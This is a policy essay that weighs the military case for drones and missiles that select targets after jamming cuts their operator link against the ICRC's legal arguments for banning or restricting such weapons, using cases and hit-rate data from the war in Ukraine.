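# Weapons that choose targets without a communication link: military gains against loss of recall, deception and unpredictability

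## What a weapon does when its link to the operator is cut

Armed drones and some missiles depend on a radio link to their operator, who uses it to see through the weapon's camera, steer the weapon, pick its target and break off the attack. Armies try to cut each other's links by jamming, which drowns the radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Weapon makers have responded by having an onboard computer do part of the operator's work. If the computer does enough of this work, the weapon has communication-independent autonomy, meaning that it can select and attack targets without contact with an operator. Such a weapon remains useful when the radio fails, but nobody can then correct it or call it off. Governments, armed forces and humanitarian organisations have argued for more than a decade over what to do about these weapons.

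*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes an attack in which a drone lost its link to the pilot. A Russian drone team appeared to have moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, and jammers had already defeated two attacks by remote-controlled quadcopters. For the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, flew a Bumblebee quadcopter, which a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supplies to Ukraine. His navigator checked the camera image against a digital map, the two agreed on a building, and Lipa handed the rest of the flight to the onboard software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept adjusting its heading and speed, and it exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any soldiers.

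A weapon that loses contact can stop or carry on alone. At Borysivka, carrying on looks easy to defend because two people had checked the building shortly before the signal was lost. If the link had failed several kilometres earlier, before the crew had settled on a building, a drone that carried on would have needed software to find something to attack, and the crew would have learned what it had found only afterwards, if at all.

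### What the link carries and how jamming breaks it

The link carries video from the weapon's camera to the operator, along with the weapon's position, height and heading, and it carries back commands such as turn, descend, lock on and abort. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through goggles showing the camera's view, uses separate radio links for video and control, according to the website Military Machine. Losing either can spoil an attack, because the pilot needs video to aim and, without the control link, may still see the target but can't control the drone.

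A drone's command and video links fail in different ways. The drone receives commands from the pilot's transmitter, so as it approaches a target with a jammer beside it, the jamming signal gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker. Such jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions in Ukraine, according to The New York Times, and also appeared on expensive equipment such as tanks and air-defence systems. The drone sends video back to an antenna near the pilot, and this signal can drop out without enemy interference when the drone dives and hills, buildings or the curve of the Earth block it. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the link in the last seconds of an attack, when it is most needed.

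Many weapons find their position using satellite signals such as GPS, which are very faint when they arrive and therefore vulnerable to jamming. Military Machine gives the range of small Russian jammers against GPS as 24 kilometres. An enemy can also spoof a receiver by sending false signals that it accepts as real. Spoofing can be harder to notice than jamming because the receiver still produces a position, and the weapon steers by it.

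Some remedies for jamming leave the choice of target to a person. Murdoch reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) that Russia has fitted its Geran attack drones with stored images of terrain so that they can navigate without satellites. This does not by itself change who picks the target. A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone keeps the pilot in full contact with no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, put cable drones at 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a cable can snag or snap, and it limits range, so a weapon aimed at a city hundreds of kilometres away has to use a radio link or operate without any link.

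### From giving up to searching for a target

Designers decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operator, because nobody can send it new instructions after that. This lost-link behaviour may give the weapon almost no independence or a great deal.

At the lowest level of autonomy, losing the link ends the attack. An ordinary FPV drone often crashes. A more capable aircraft can land or fly back to its launch point if it can still determine its position, so an enemy who jams satellite positioning as well as the radio link may also prevent it from returning.

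A weapon can also wait, circling or climbing to where reception may be better, and resume the attack only once the operator is back in contact. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the limits its commander intended to break off or get further input from its operator, which leaves room for waiting. But waiting uses up battery or fuel and exposes the weapon to fire, and when the battery or fuel runs low the weapon has to do something else.

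The next step up is to continue to a target that a person has already chosen. In the simplest version, an autopilot holds the drone on its last flight path, which could work tolerably well against a stationary target, according to TWZ's *Automated terminal attack capability*. Terminal guidance is more capable. The pilot places a cursor over an object in the video and confirms it, and onboard software then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers towards it over the last stretch of flight. One Ukrainian module of this kind, the TFL-1, covers the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Another, NORDA Dynamics' Underdog, started at 400 metres and reached 2,000 by the summer of 2025.

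The New York Times watched a test of the Underdog in which a pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, took his hands off the controls, and took over again just before impact. He could do that only because his link was working; if it had been jammed, the drone would have flown on into the car. The test was also easy, in daylight and at low speed, with a single car in open country. Among parked cars or in traffic, a tracker might switch to another vehicle, and the drone would then hit something its pilot never picked, even though nobody meant to let it choose.

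The most autonomous weapons search an area and attack whatever fits a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings they treat as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives as examples the shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature of a military vehicle. The person who launches such a weapon knows what kind of target it will attack and roughly where, but not which specific target or when.

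Russia's V2U drone appears to work this way. *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* (Euromaidan Press) reports that it can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and needs no control link, so there is none to jam. Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence and from wreckage, and as late as December 2025 The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. The evidence from a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is firmer. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software looked for a type of object it could recognise, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed three civilians. The drones that investigators recovered in the city had no antennas, and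 the onboard computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could see in its code which kinds of target it would attack.

Ukraine may have gone as far. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has described a test in which ten drones cut their own link, searched for targets and struck them without a human taking part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, so for now the claim rests on his account alone.

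Only this last behaviour involves target selection by the machine. The Department of Defense uses that term for identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to attack. A drone that crashes, turns back or waits attacks nothing while it is out of contact, and one that homes in on a locked building is attacking a target that a person chose. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a borderline case. Ukrainian officials and the experts Kramer interviewed considered the tank to be the target and held that software picked it, but one could also say that the operators chose the gas station and left only the point of impact to the software.

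### Categories of autonomy, and how a weapon moves between them

The US definitions also depend on who selects the target. A weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The V2U, if the reports are right, is an example, and so are warship defences that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Armies have also long used simpler weapons that nobody can recall, such as mines.

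A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone, were semi-autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when it could pursue the chosen target even after losing its data connection. Terminal guidance therefore does not make a weapon autonomous under the US definition.

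An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an operator "on the loop" who watches and can intervene.

The Switchblade and the Altius are also loitering munitions, armed drones that can wait or search over an area before they attack. The term describes how a weapon flies, not who selects its target. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition in use since the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars by itself and, according to Just Security, is arguably autonomous under the US definition. A loitering munition whose pilot picks every target is semi-autonomous.

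These labels often describe how an army has chosen to use a machine rather than what the machine can do. The Altius can by some accounts carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous as it was then used. Drones with identical airframes and sensors may behave differently when the link is cut, depending on their software. If the software requires consent before each attack, the drone cannot attack and has to turn back or wait. If it allows attacks unless someone objects, the drone can go on attacking, and an operator's objection will not reach it.

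A cut link damages supervision most directly. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three requirements for supervision: the operator must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, through a communication link or physical controls. Nobody can reach physical controls on a drone in the air, so a drone that keeps attacking after its link fails is unsupervised, even if its documentation describes it as operator-supervised.

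Jamming alone can reduce human control over a weapon. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, has said that Russian Shahed drones that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until their fuel runs out. *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports his account of an attack on 2 December 2026 that killed nine people. He said that one electronic warfare system over the capital blocked GPS and another blocked radio control, so the drones were striking more or less anywhere under their own guidance. If he is right, the defenders' jamming worked but left the drones under less human control. His account is one official's reading on the day of the attack, and he added that Russia had used a different algorithm from the usual one, so it does not settle what the software on those drones was doing.

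The categories are even harder to apply when targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Under the US directive, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected, and without a link the commander cannot tell them whether to proceed.

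A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without a data connection to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there. Its maker, STM, rejects that conclusion and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

### The legal rules and the four positions

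International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons with or without a link. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

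People who accept all three rules still disagree about what a weapon should do when its link to the operator is cut. Some want it to keep fighting. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times in 2025 that his country had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat.

Others put keeping control first. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and restrict the rest. At a UN conference in November 2026, states did not agree to start negotiating one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

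A third, intermediate position is for a person to decide before launch what the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. The weapon then works alone within those limits. The fourth position is to keep a low-data-rate link that resists jamming but carries only short messages or small images, so that a person can still approve a target or call off the attack.

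## The case that weapons must keep working under jamming

An army that steers its drones by radio gives its enemy a way to stop many of them at once, because one transmitter on the right frequencies can cut off every drone within range from its operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the link to the operator the "one critical weakness" that today's uncrewed systems share.

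In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers shortened the range of the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, and broke its communications. The drone's reputation among Ukrainian soldiers suffered. Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it could not change frequency to escape interference. The company gave this account to Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

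Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023, makes this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) with a possible Indo-Pacific war in mind. He thinks the war in Ukraine has shown that AI-enabled weapons are necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He considers them even more important for a military that expects to fight "without reliable communications". He imagines a future air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, uses a computer vision algorithm to look for a target and steers into it. He writes that "there is no ability to overrule the missile after launch".

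Horowitz does not think this removes human responsibility, because a commander would still authorise the use of force and an operator would still launch the missile, as with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service. The comparison works well for recall, since the crew cannot count on calling back either missile. It is weaker for target selection, because a pilot ordinarily fires an AIM-120 at an aircraft already on the radar, whereas the future missile would find its own target.

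He also limits the argument. He thinks it is easier to show that an algorithm can accurately attack ships or aircraft than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would probably need close human oversight and a narrow mission. As a rule of thumb, he finds it easier to see such weapons working the "cleaner" the battlefield is. His argument therefore supports letting machines select targets at sea and in the air far more than in a town. However, nearly all the combat evidence comes from a land war, and mostly from drones whose targets a person still picks.

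### Distance, numbers and radio silence

Terrain and distance also cut links, and relay aircraft are not always available. Even a working link can be too slow. An FPV pilot's signal may lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Keeping a link is harder for Ukrainian drones bound for targets deep inside Russia, which have to cross a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

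A second difficulty is that many things may need attention at once. Horowitz points to the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are approaching than a person can track and engage. The Phalanx is a good precedent for letting a machine fire at machine speed, but its crew is on the same ship, so it is a poor precedent for weapons that lose contact with their operators.

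Attackers are limited by a shortage of people. A typical strike by one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming displays, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A hundred simultaneous strikes would therefore tie up several hundred people. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officers told Bondar that their central aim is to take their own soldiers out of direct combat. Soldiers can also learn to use onboard guidance in less than a day, whereas the basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks and proficiency can take months.

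Radio transmissions also expose pilots and their drones. An enemy with direction-finding receivers can trace a control signal to the pilot's position and shell it, and can pick up a drone's video broadcast as a warning that it is coming. Terminal guidance only partly solves this problem, since the pilot has to transmit until the drone has locked on. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, hopes to build a drone that takes off, flies to a point its pilot has marked on a map, drops a bomb and returns without sending any signal. Commanders who want radio silence would then choose to attack without a link even when it isn't jammed.

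### What Ukrainian units have measured

Ukrainian soldiers who use terminal guidance tend to speak well of it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said that without the extra guidance his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands the 58th Motorized Infantry Brigade, said that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module helped his troops overcome jamming and strike in difficult conditions. United24 Media took that remark from the company's own announcement. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn call alternatives to the radio link "vital" under jamming in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, and they also use the TFL-1 as their example.

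In July 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units were hitting their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent, and blamed the misses mainly on jamming. The official, whose remarks appear in The Christian Science Monitor, predicted that AI guidance could raise the hit rate to around 80 per cent.

Bondar's study, published the following year, is the usual source for the claim that this has happened. It puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for drones that depend on a pilot throughout, and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones that guide themselves on the final approach. One or two drones per target can often do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a hit rate of 12 per cent means an average of between eight and nine drones per hit, and a rate of 75 per cent means an average of 1.3.

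But these figures come from interviews. Bondar reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, which gives them some support, but a forecast of 80 per cent had been circulating since 2024 and some of her sources sell the equipment. Interviews also can't separate the effect of jamming from that of pilot skill, weather or the kind of target. According to the study, highly skilled operators hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones under manual control. For them, a rise to 70 or 80 per cent would be roughly a doubling, well short of the three- to fourfold gain in the study's summary. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point, so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the part where the armour is thin.

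A later count from one unit is closer to a measurement. Major Maksym Gromov said that his troops had launched 608 Lupynis drones with terminal guidance over five months and that 436 had hit their targets, including 284 moving vehicles or people. That is a hit rate of 72 per cent, give or take about four percentage points for chance. The unit's reach also grew from three kilometres to ten. Resilience Media (2026) reports that Gromov gave these figures at a closed event that The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, had helped to organise. He gave no comparable count for ordinary drones flown by the same crews against similar targets, so his figures show that the drones hit often but not how much the guidance contributed.

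DroneXL (2026) cites preliminary brigade-level data in which the TFL-1 raised hit rates from 20 to 80 per cent. In Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*, the manufacturer makes the more modest claim that it yields two to four times as many successful missions and adds 10 per cent to the cost of each drone.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most detailed account of remote control, with statistics Jajcay kept during six months with an FPV team in the Donbas. In 43 per cent of the team's sorties, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent. Ukrainian jammers the team had not been warned about accounted for about 3 per cent more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. Jajcay does not say how many sorties the team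 flew, and his figures cover only one team, in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting.

His figures allow a rough check on the larger claims. The team hit with 43 of every 69 drones that enemy jamming did not bring down, or 62 per cent. If terminal guidance had saved all the jammed drones, and they had hit as often as the rest, the team's overall rate would have risen from 43 to 62 per cent. To reach 70 or 80 per cent, the software would also have had to prevent misses unrelated to enemy jamming, such as those caused by pilot error or a weak signal near the ground. It may well do so, since it keeps steering when a pilot would have lost the picture, but then part of the gain credited to jamming resistance comes from better aim.

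Jajcay's 31 per cent is far below the estimate, which DroneXL repeats from another press report, that jamming makes roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Jajcay's team turned down missions when bad weather, faulty equipment or interference made them hopeless. When he includes those refusals, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent, which means that between 30 and 53 per cent of requested missions never took off. Jamming therefore prevented some missions as well as bringing down drones in flight, though terminal guidance would not have helped with bad weather or faulty equipment. Conditions also vary widely along the front and have changed since he left.

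On these numbers, terminal guidance would more than pay for itself. A sortie cost about $500, so each hit cost about $1,160 in materiel. Adding a TFL-1 at about $70 and raising the hit rate to 62 per cent would cut the cost per hit to about $920, and the module would break even at a hit rate of 49 per cent. Jajcay's complaint was that most of his team's sorties went to targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. He could not remember the team ever hitting anything beyond the range of mortars. His objection would still hold at a higher hit rate, but it does not apply to drones that strike beyond mortar range. By 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues, Ukrainian drones were striking 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front.

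### Ten drones against a jammer

A worked example can separate the effect of terminal guidance from what machine target selection would add. The inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an army sends ten drones at a target with a jammer beside it. Under remote control, each drone has a 0.25 chance of keeping its link until impact and, if it does, a 0.7 chance of hitting. With terminal guidance, the link has to last only until the pilot hands over control. It has a 0.8 chance of lasting that long, and the drone then has a 0.75 chance of hitting. A drone that selects its own target needs no link. It has a 0.95 chance of arriving but only a 0.6 chance of hitting the right thing, because it has to find the target as well as steer to it.

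Multiplying the two chances by ten gives the average number of hits. The last column shows the same calculation for a link that fails much earlier in the flight, leaving only one drone in ten in contact at handover.

| Method | Chance of getting far enough | Chance of a hit after that | Hits from ten drones | Hits if the link fails early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.75 | at most 0.7 |
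| Terminal guidance | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Onboard selection | 0.95 | 0.60 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Near the front, most of the gain may not require machines to select targets. Terminal guidance more than triples the number of hits there, and letting the drone choose its target brings no further improvement. With these inputs, terminal guidance outperforms onboard selection as long as the link has at least a 0.76 chance of lasting until handover. Below that, onboard selection does better, by a very large margin when the link fails early.

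Ten drones flying at one target meet the same jammer, so they tend to lose their links together. An average of 1.75 hits could therefore mean seven hits on one day in four and none on the other three. An army can't plan an assault around such a weapon even if its average is tolerable, which is another reason soldiers value guidance that keeps working under jamming.

The numbers for the front are plausible because the jammers there have a short range. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers reach only about 200 to 300 metres, while recognition software on Ukrainian drones can lock on from about one kilometre on average in combat and from up to two in good conditions. The pilot can therefore choose the target while the drone is still outside the jammed zone. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. Some drones can also cross a belt of jamming on the way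 to the target area. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the signal returns. The pilot then looks for a target as usual.

Russia can respond by jamming beyond the range at which the software can lock on, though this takes large generators and specialised equipment. If it succeeds, a clean handover becomes less likely, and conditions at the front begin to resemble those in the last column of the table.

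Long range doesn't always require machine selection either. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, has struck targets more than 1,250 kilometres away and reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Because a refinery doesn't move, people can choose it days ahead. Before each mission, the drone's operators receive a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target minute by minute. Drones of this class typically follow a route of more than a thousand waypoints and, like the Russian Geran, navigate by stored images of terrain. The Lyutyi's final approach was still mainly manual when Bondar wrote, and Ukrainian officials would not tell her how the operators stayed in contact with the drone.

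Planners can't select a target days ahead if it moves or nobody has found it yet, as with a supply convoy, a mobile missile launcher or a warship. A weapon sent against one of these that loses contact early has to find the target on its own or turn back. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes fixed-wing drones with AI guidance that began hitting Russian convoys in the spring of 2026, in a zone reaching around 150 miles from the front. In his account, the software steers the drone home after the operator loses contact, which suggests that even on these missions contact often lasts until quite late in the flight. He thinks AI guidance has largely solved the problem that defeated Jajcay's team.

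The 0.6 for onboard selection is the most doubtful figure in the example, because the Ukrainian hit rates all come from drones whose operators picked the targets. Developers are working on onboard selection. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, has software that recognises infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, and its drones can take an uploaded mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communications. Odd Systems, a sister company of The Fourth Law, is testing drones that fly a fully autonomous route and strike targets from a preloaded database. Success in such tests would show that the drones can find something to attack, but a commander would also want to know what happens to the four in ten that arrive and do not hit the intended target. With terminal guidance, a miss usually lands near an object that a person chose, whereas a drone that selects wrongly may accurately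 hit something else.

The 0.95 chance of arrival also leaves out enemy fire. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that about 10 per cent of long-range drones reach their targets when Russian air defences are saturated or broken through. At that rate, ten drones choosing their own targets would average 0.6 hits instead of 5.7. Operating without a radio link protects a drone from jammers but not from missiles and guns, so at long range an army may gain more from using more drones or better routes.

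### Cables and better radios

An army facing jamming could keep human pilots in control by using a cable or a better radio. Over short distances, this is a strong objection to the case for autonomy. If a fibre-optic cable held nine times out of ten, the ten drones in the example would average 6.3 hits, more than with either kind of autonomy. The Atlantic Council credits Russian cable-guided drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region untenable before its forces withdrew in March 2025.

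Supporters of this case reply that cable is heavy and limits a drone's range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that most units fly cable drones to between 15 and 25 kilometres, although some crews go considerably further, and that the spool alone weighs over a kilogram. The drones can't easily circle or double back without tangling the line. When Jajcay wrote, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled a drone's price. Cable drones were also in short supply. In January 2026 they made up no more than 15 per cent of the drones along the whole front, far below the share Ukraine's National Guard reported for its own units that September.

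Radios have improved as well. A drone officer interviewed in Kyiv Post's *‘Smarter, More Advanced, More Modern’* says that the enemy cannot jam the entire spectrum, so crews map the jammed areas, plan routes around them and look for usable frequencies. But his aim is to hold the success rate steady as Russia adds jammers, which suggests that crews are keeping pace with the jamming rather than overcoming it. Larger aircraft can do better. In 2024 the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, passed a Ukrainian test against seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found an air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. A reconnaissance drone probably has to send back far more data than an operator would need to approve a target over a low-data-rate link.

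### What rivals are doing

Supporters of autonomy also argue that holding back will not stop anyone else. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes a race between Russia and Ukraine to field AI drones, partly to get round jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports a warning from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, that his country must master such drones before the battlefield becomes "totally ruthless", which he expects by 2027. *Defining Autonomy* argues that for the United States "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement and a country that only deliberates will not learn as fast.

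It is unclear how far ahead Russia is. The same CSIS paper says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest with the V2U, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report for a Norwegian engineering magazine, suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily.

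An army facing drones with no link to jam needs other defences against them, but it doesn't necessarily need to build such drones itself. If terminal guidance produces as many hits near the front as drones that pick their own targets, Ukraine has no reason to build those drones for use there just because Russia has them. The reason to build them is stronger where the link fails early and the targets move, because an army without them gives up attacks its enemy can make.

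The CSIS paper draws a fairly limited conclusion. It recommends that the United States experiment now, in training and exercises under its own control, to learn how autonomous systems behave and where they fail before a war forces the decision. An army could do this without letting any weapon choose its own targets in combat.

Each side can also justify these weapons by pointing to its rival's. Moscow can cite Ukrainian tests as easily as Kyiv can cite the V2U, and each can be right that stopping alone would be dangerous. That is a good argument against one country giving up such weapons by itself. It is much weaker against a treaty that bound both, where it would have to rest on doubts about whether anyone could verify what a drone's software can do. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose army has as much to gain from autonomy as any, has presented the race as a danger. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing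 the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports his warning that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

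## The case of the ICRC and other critics against losing control

The military case for weapons that work without a link rests on how often they reach and hit their targets, but the ICRC's argument starts with how little the person who launches one can know beforehand. The ICRC makes this argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper published in October 2025 and reissued that December with a summary and small revisions. The paper deals only with weapons that select their own targets, so neither its argument nor the rules the ICRC proposes cover the terminal guidance behind Ukraine's reported gains.

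### From an unknown target to an unlawful attack

The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and probably won't know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. In a position paper, the ICRC (2021) described these weapons as ones that "fire themselves".

Software can measure heat or shape, but the ICRC argues that legal duties fall on people, so a person has to judge whether an object is a military objective, how much civilian harm to expect and whether the military advantage justifies that harm. The answers depend on time and place. For example, a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way.

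When the person has to make this judgement depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that if a machine picks the moment to strike. The ICRC says the attack begins at activation, because no human takes part after that, and notes that several treaty rules on landmines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. On this view, a commander must assess, before launch, every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and time it is active, and must allow for any reasonably foreseeable change of circumstances.

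A drone like the V2U, flying for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour with a camera that covers 250 metres on either side (an assumed figure), would search about 30 square kilometres. The commander would have to be satisfied that everything in that area that could match the target profile was a lawful target and would remain one for the hour. This may be possible over open sea, but it is hardly possible over a town.

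The ICRC considers an attack equivalent to "blind firing" if users cannot anticipate what will set off a strike. Existing law forbids this in two ways. A weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective in its normal use is unlawful everywhere. The law also forbids some uses of other weapons, such as activating one against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could trigger it.

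One objection is that every attacker faces some uncertainty. A gunner, for example, may not know who is inside a building when the shell lands. The ICRC replies that the right comparison is with people who choose their own targets, and that people who leave the choice to a weapon face all the same uncertainty and more. This is persuasive if the commander has both kinds of weapon available. Under heavy jamming, a remote-controlled drone may be unusable, and the comparison then has to be with artillery or with not attacking.

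### What the ICRC wants states to ban and restrict

The ICRC first raised its concerns publicly in 2011 and has asked for international limits since 2015, but it did not call for binding rules until 2021. In a paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) proposes two bans and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons, and says it does not want a total ban.

The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, includes draft treaty wording for a ban on unpredictable weapons. These are weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what will make them strike, or cannot predict and limit the effects. The ban would forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons, as well as to use them.

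The other ban would cover weapons that target people. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. A soldier who is wounded can become legally protected from attack within seconds. The ICRC adds that an army using large numbers of these weapons, with no means of recognising surrender or injury, might break the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. The ban would still allow the weapons to target a tank with its crew inside. This distinction follows the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

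Weapons that neither ban covers could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel that houses troops can also be a lawful target, but only while the troops are there, and a general target profile is badly suited to tracking such changes. Users would have to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it strikes, and could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time.

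The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would fail at least two of these tests, since a gas station is not military by nature and stands among civilians. An autonomous missile that targets warships far from shipping lanes might pass every test except supervision. Horowitz, arguing from the military side, similarly says that algorithms are easier to trust against ships and aircraft than against people. He and the ICRC disagree most over whether such a missile requires new law.

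In 2021 the ICRC gave limiting targets to military objectives by nature and limiting use to places without civilians as examples of rules that states might adopt. By October 2025 it presented both as requirements, although its 2024 draft had spoken of avoiding concentrations of civilians. The ICRC kept the same proposed rules when it revised its October 2025 legal paper, but it changed what it said about timing. In the first edition it warned that the window for regulating these weapons before armies develop and use them "is closing". In the revised edition it drops this sentence, warns that emerging patterns "may become difficult to reverse", and opens by describing the use of increasingly autonomous weapons as a fact of today's conflicts.

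### Supervising a weapon that has no link

The ICRC made its demand for supervision more flexible as it tightened its demands on targets and settings. Its 2021 position called for effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, with no stated exception. A weapon designed to work without a link could not have complied. The same document listed the ability to attack despite jamming among the benefits that supporters claim for autonomy. The ICRC disputed their claims about precision and compliance with the law, but not the claim about jamming.

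Since 2024 the ICRC has asked for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". It says that if a user cannot deactivate a weapon in time, the weapon must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. The draft treaty wording adds a backup component, such as a battery, that permanently disables the weapon once exhausted. Because jamming can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one mid-flight, most autonomous weapons that rely on radio would probably need both the mechanism and the backup.

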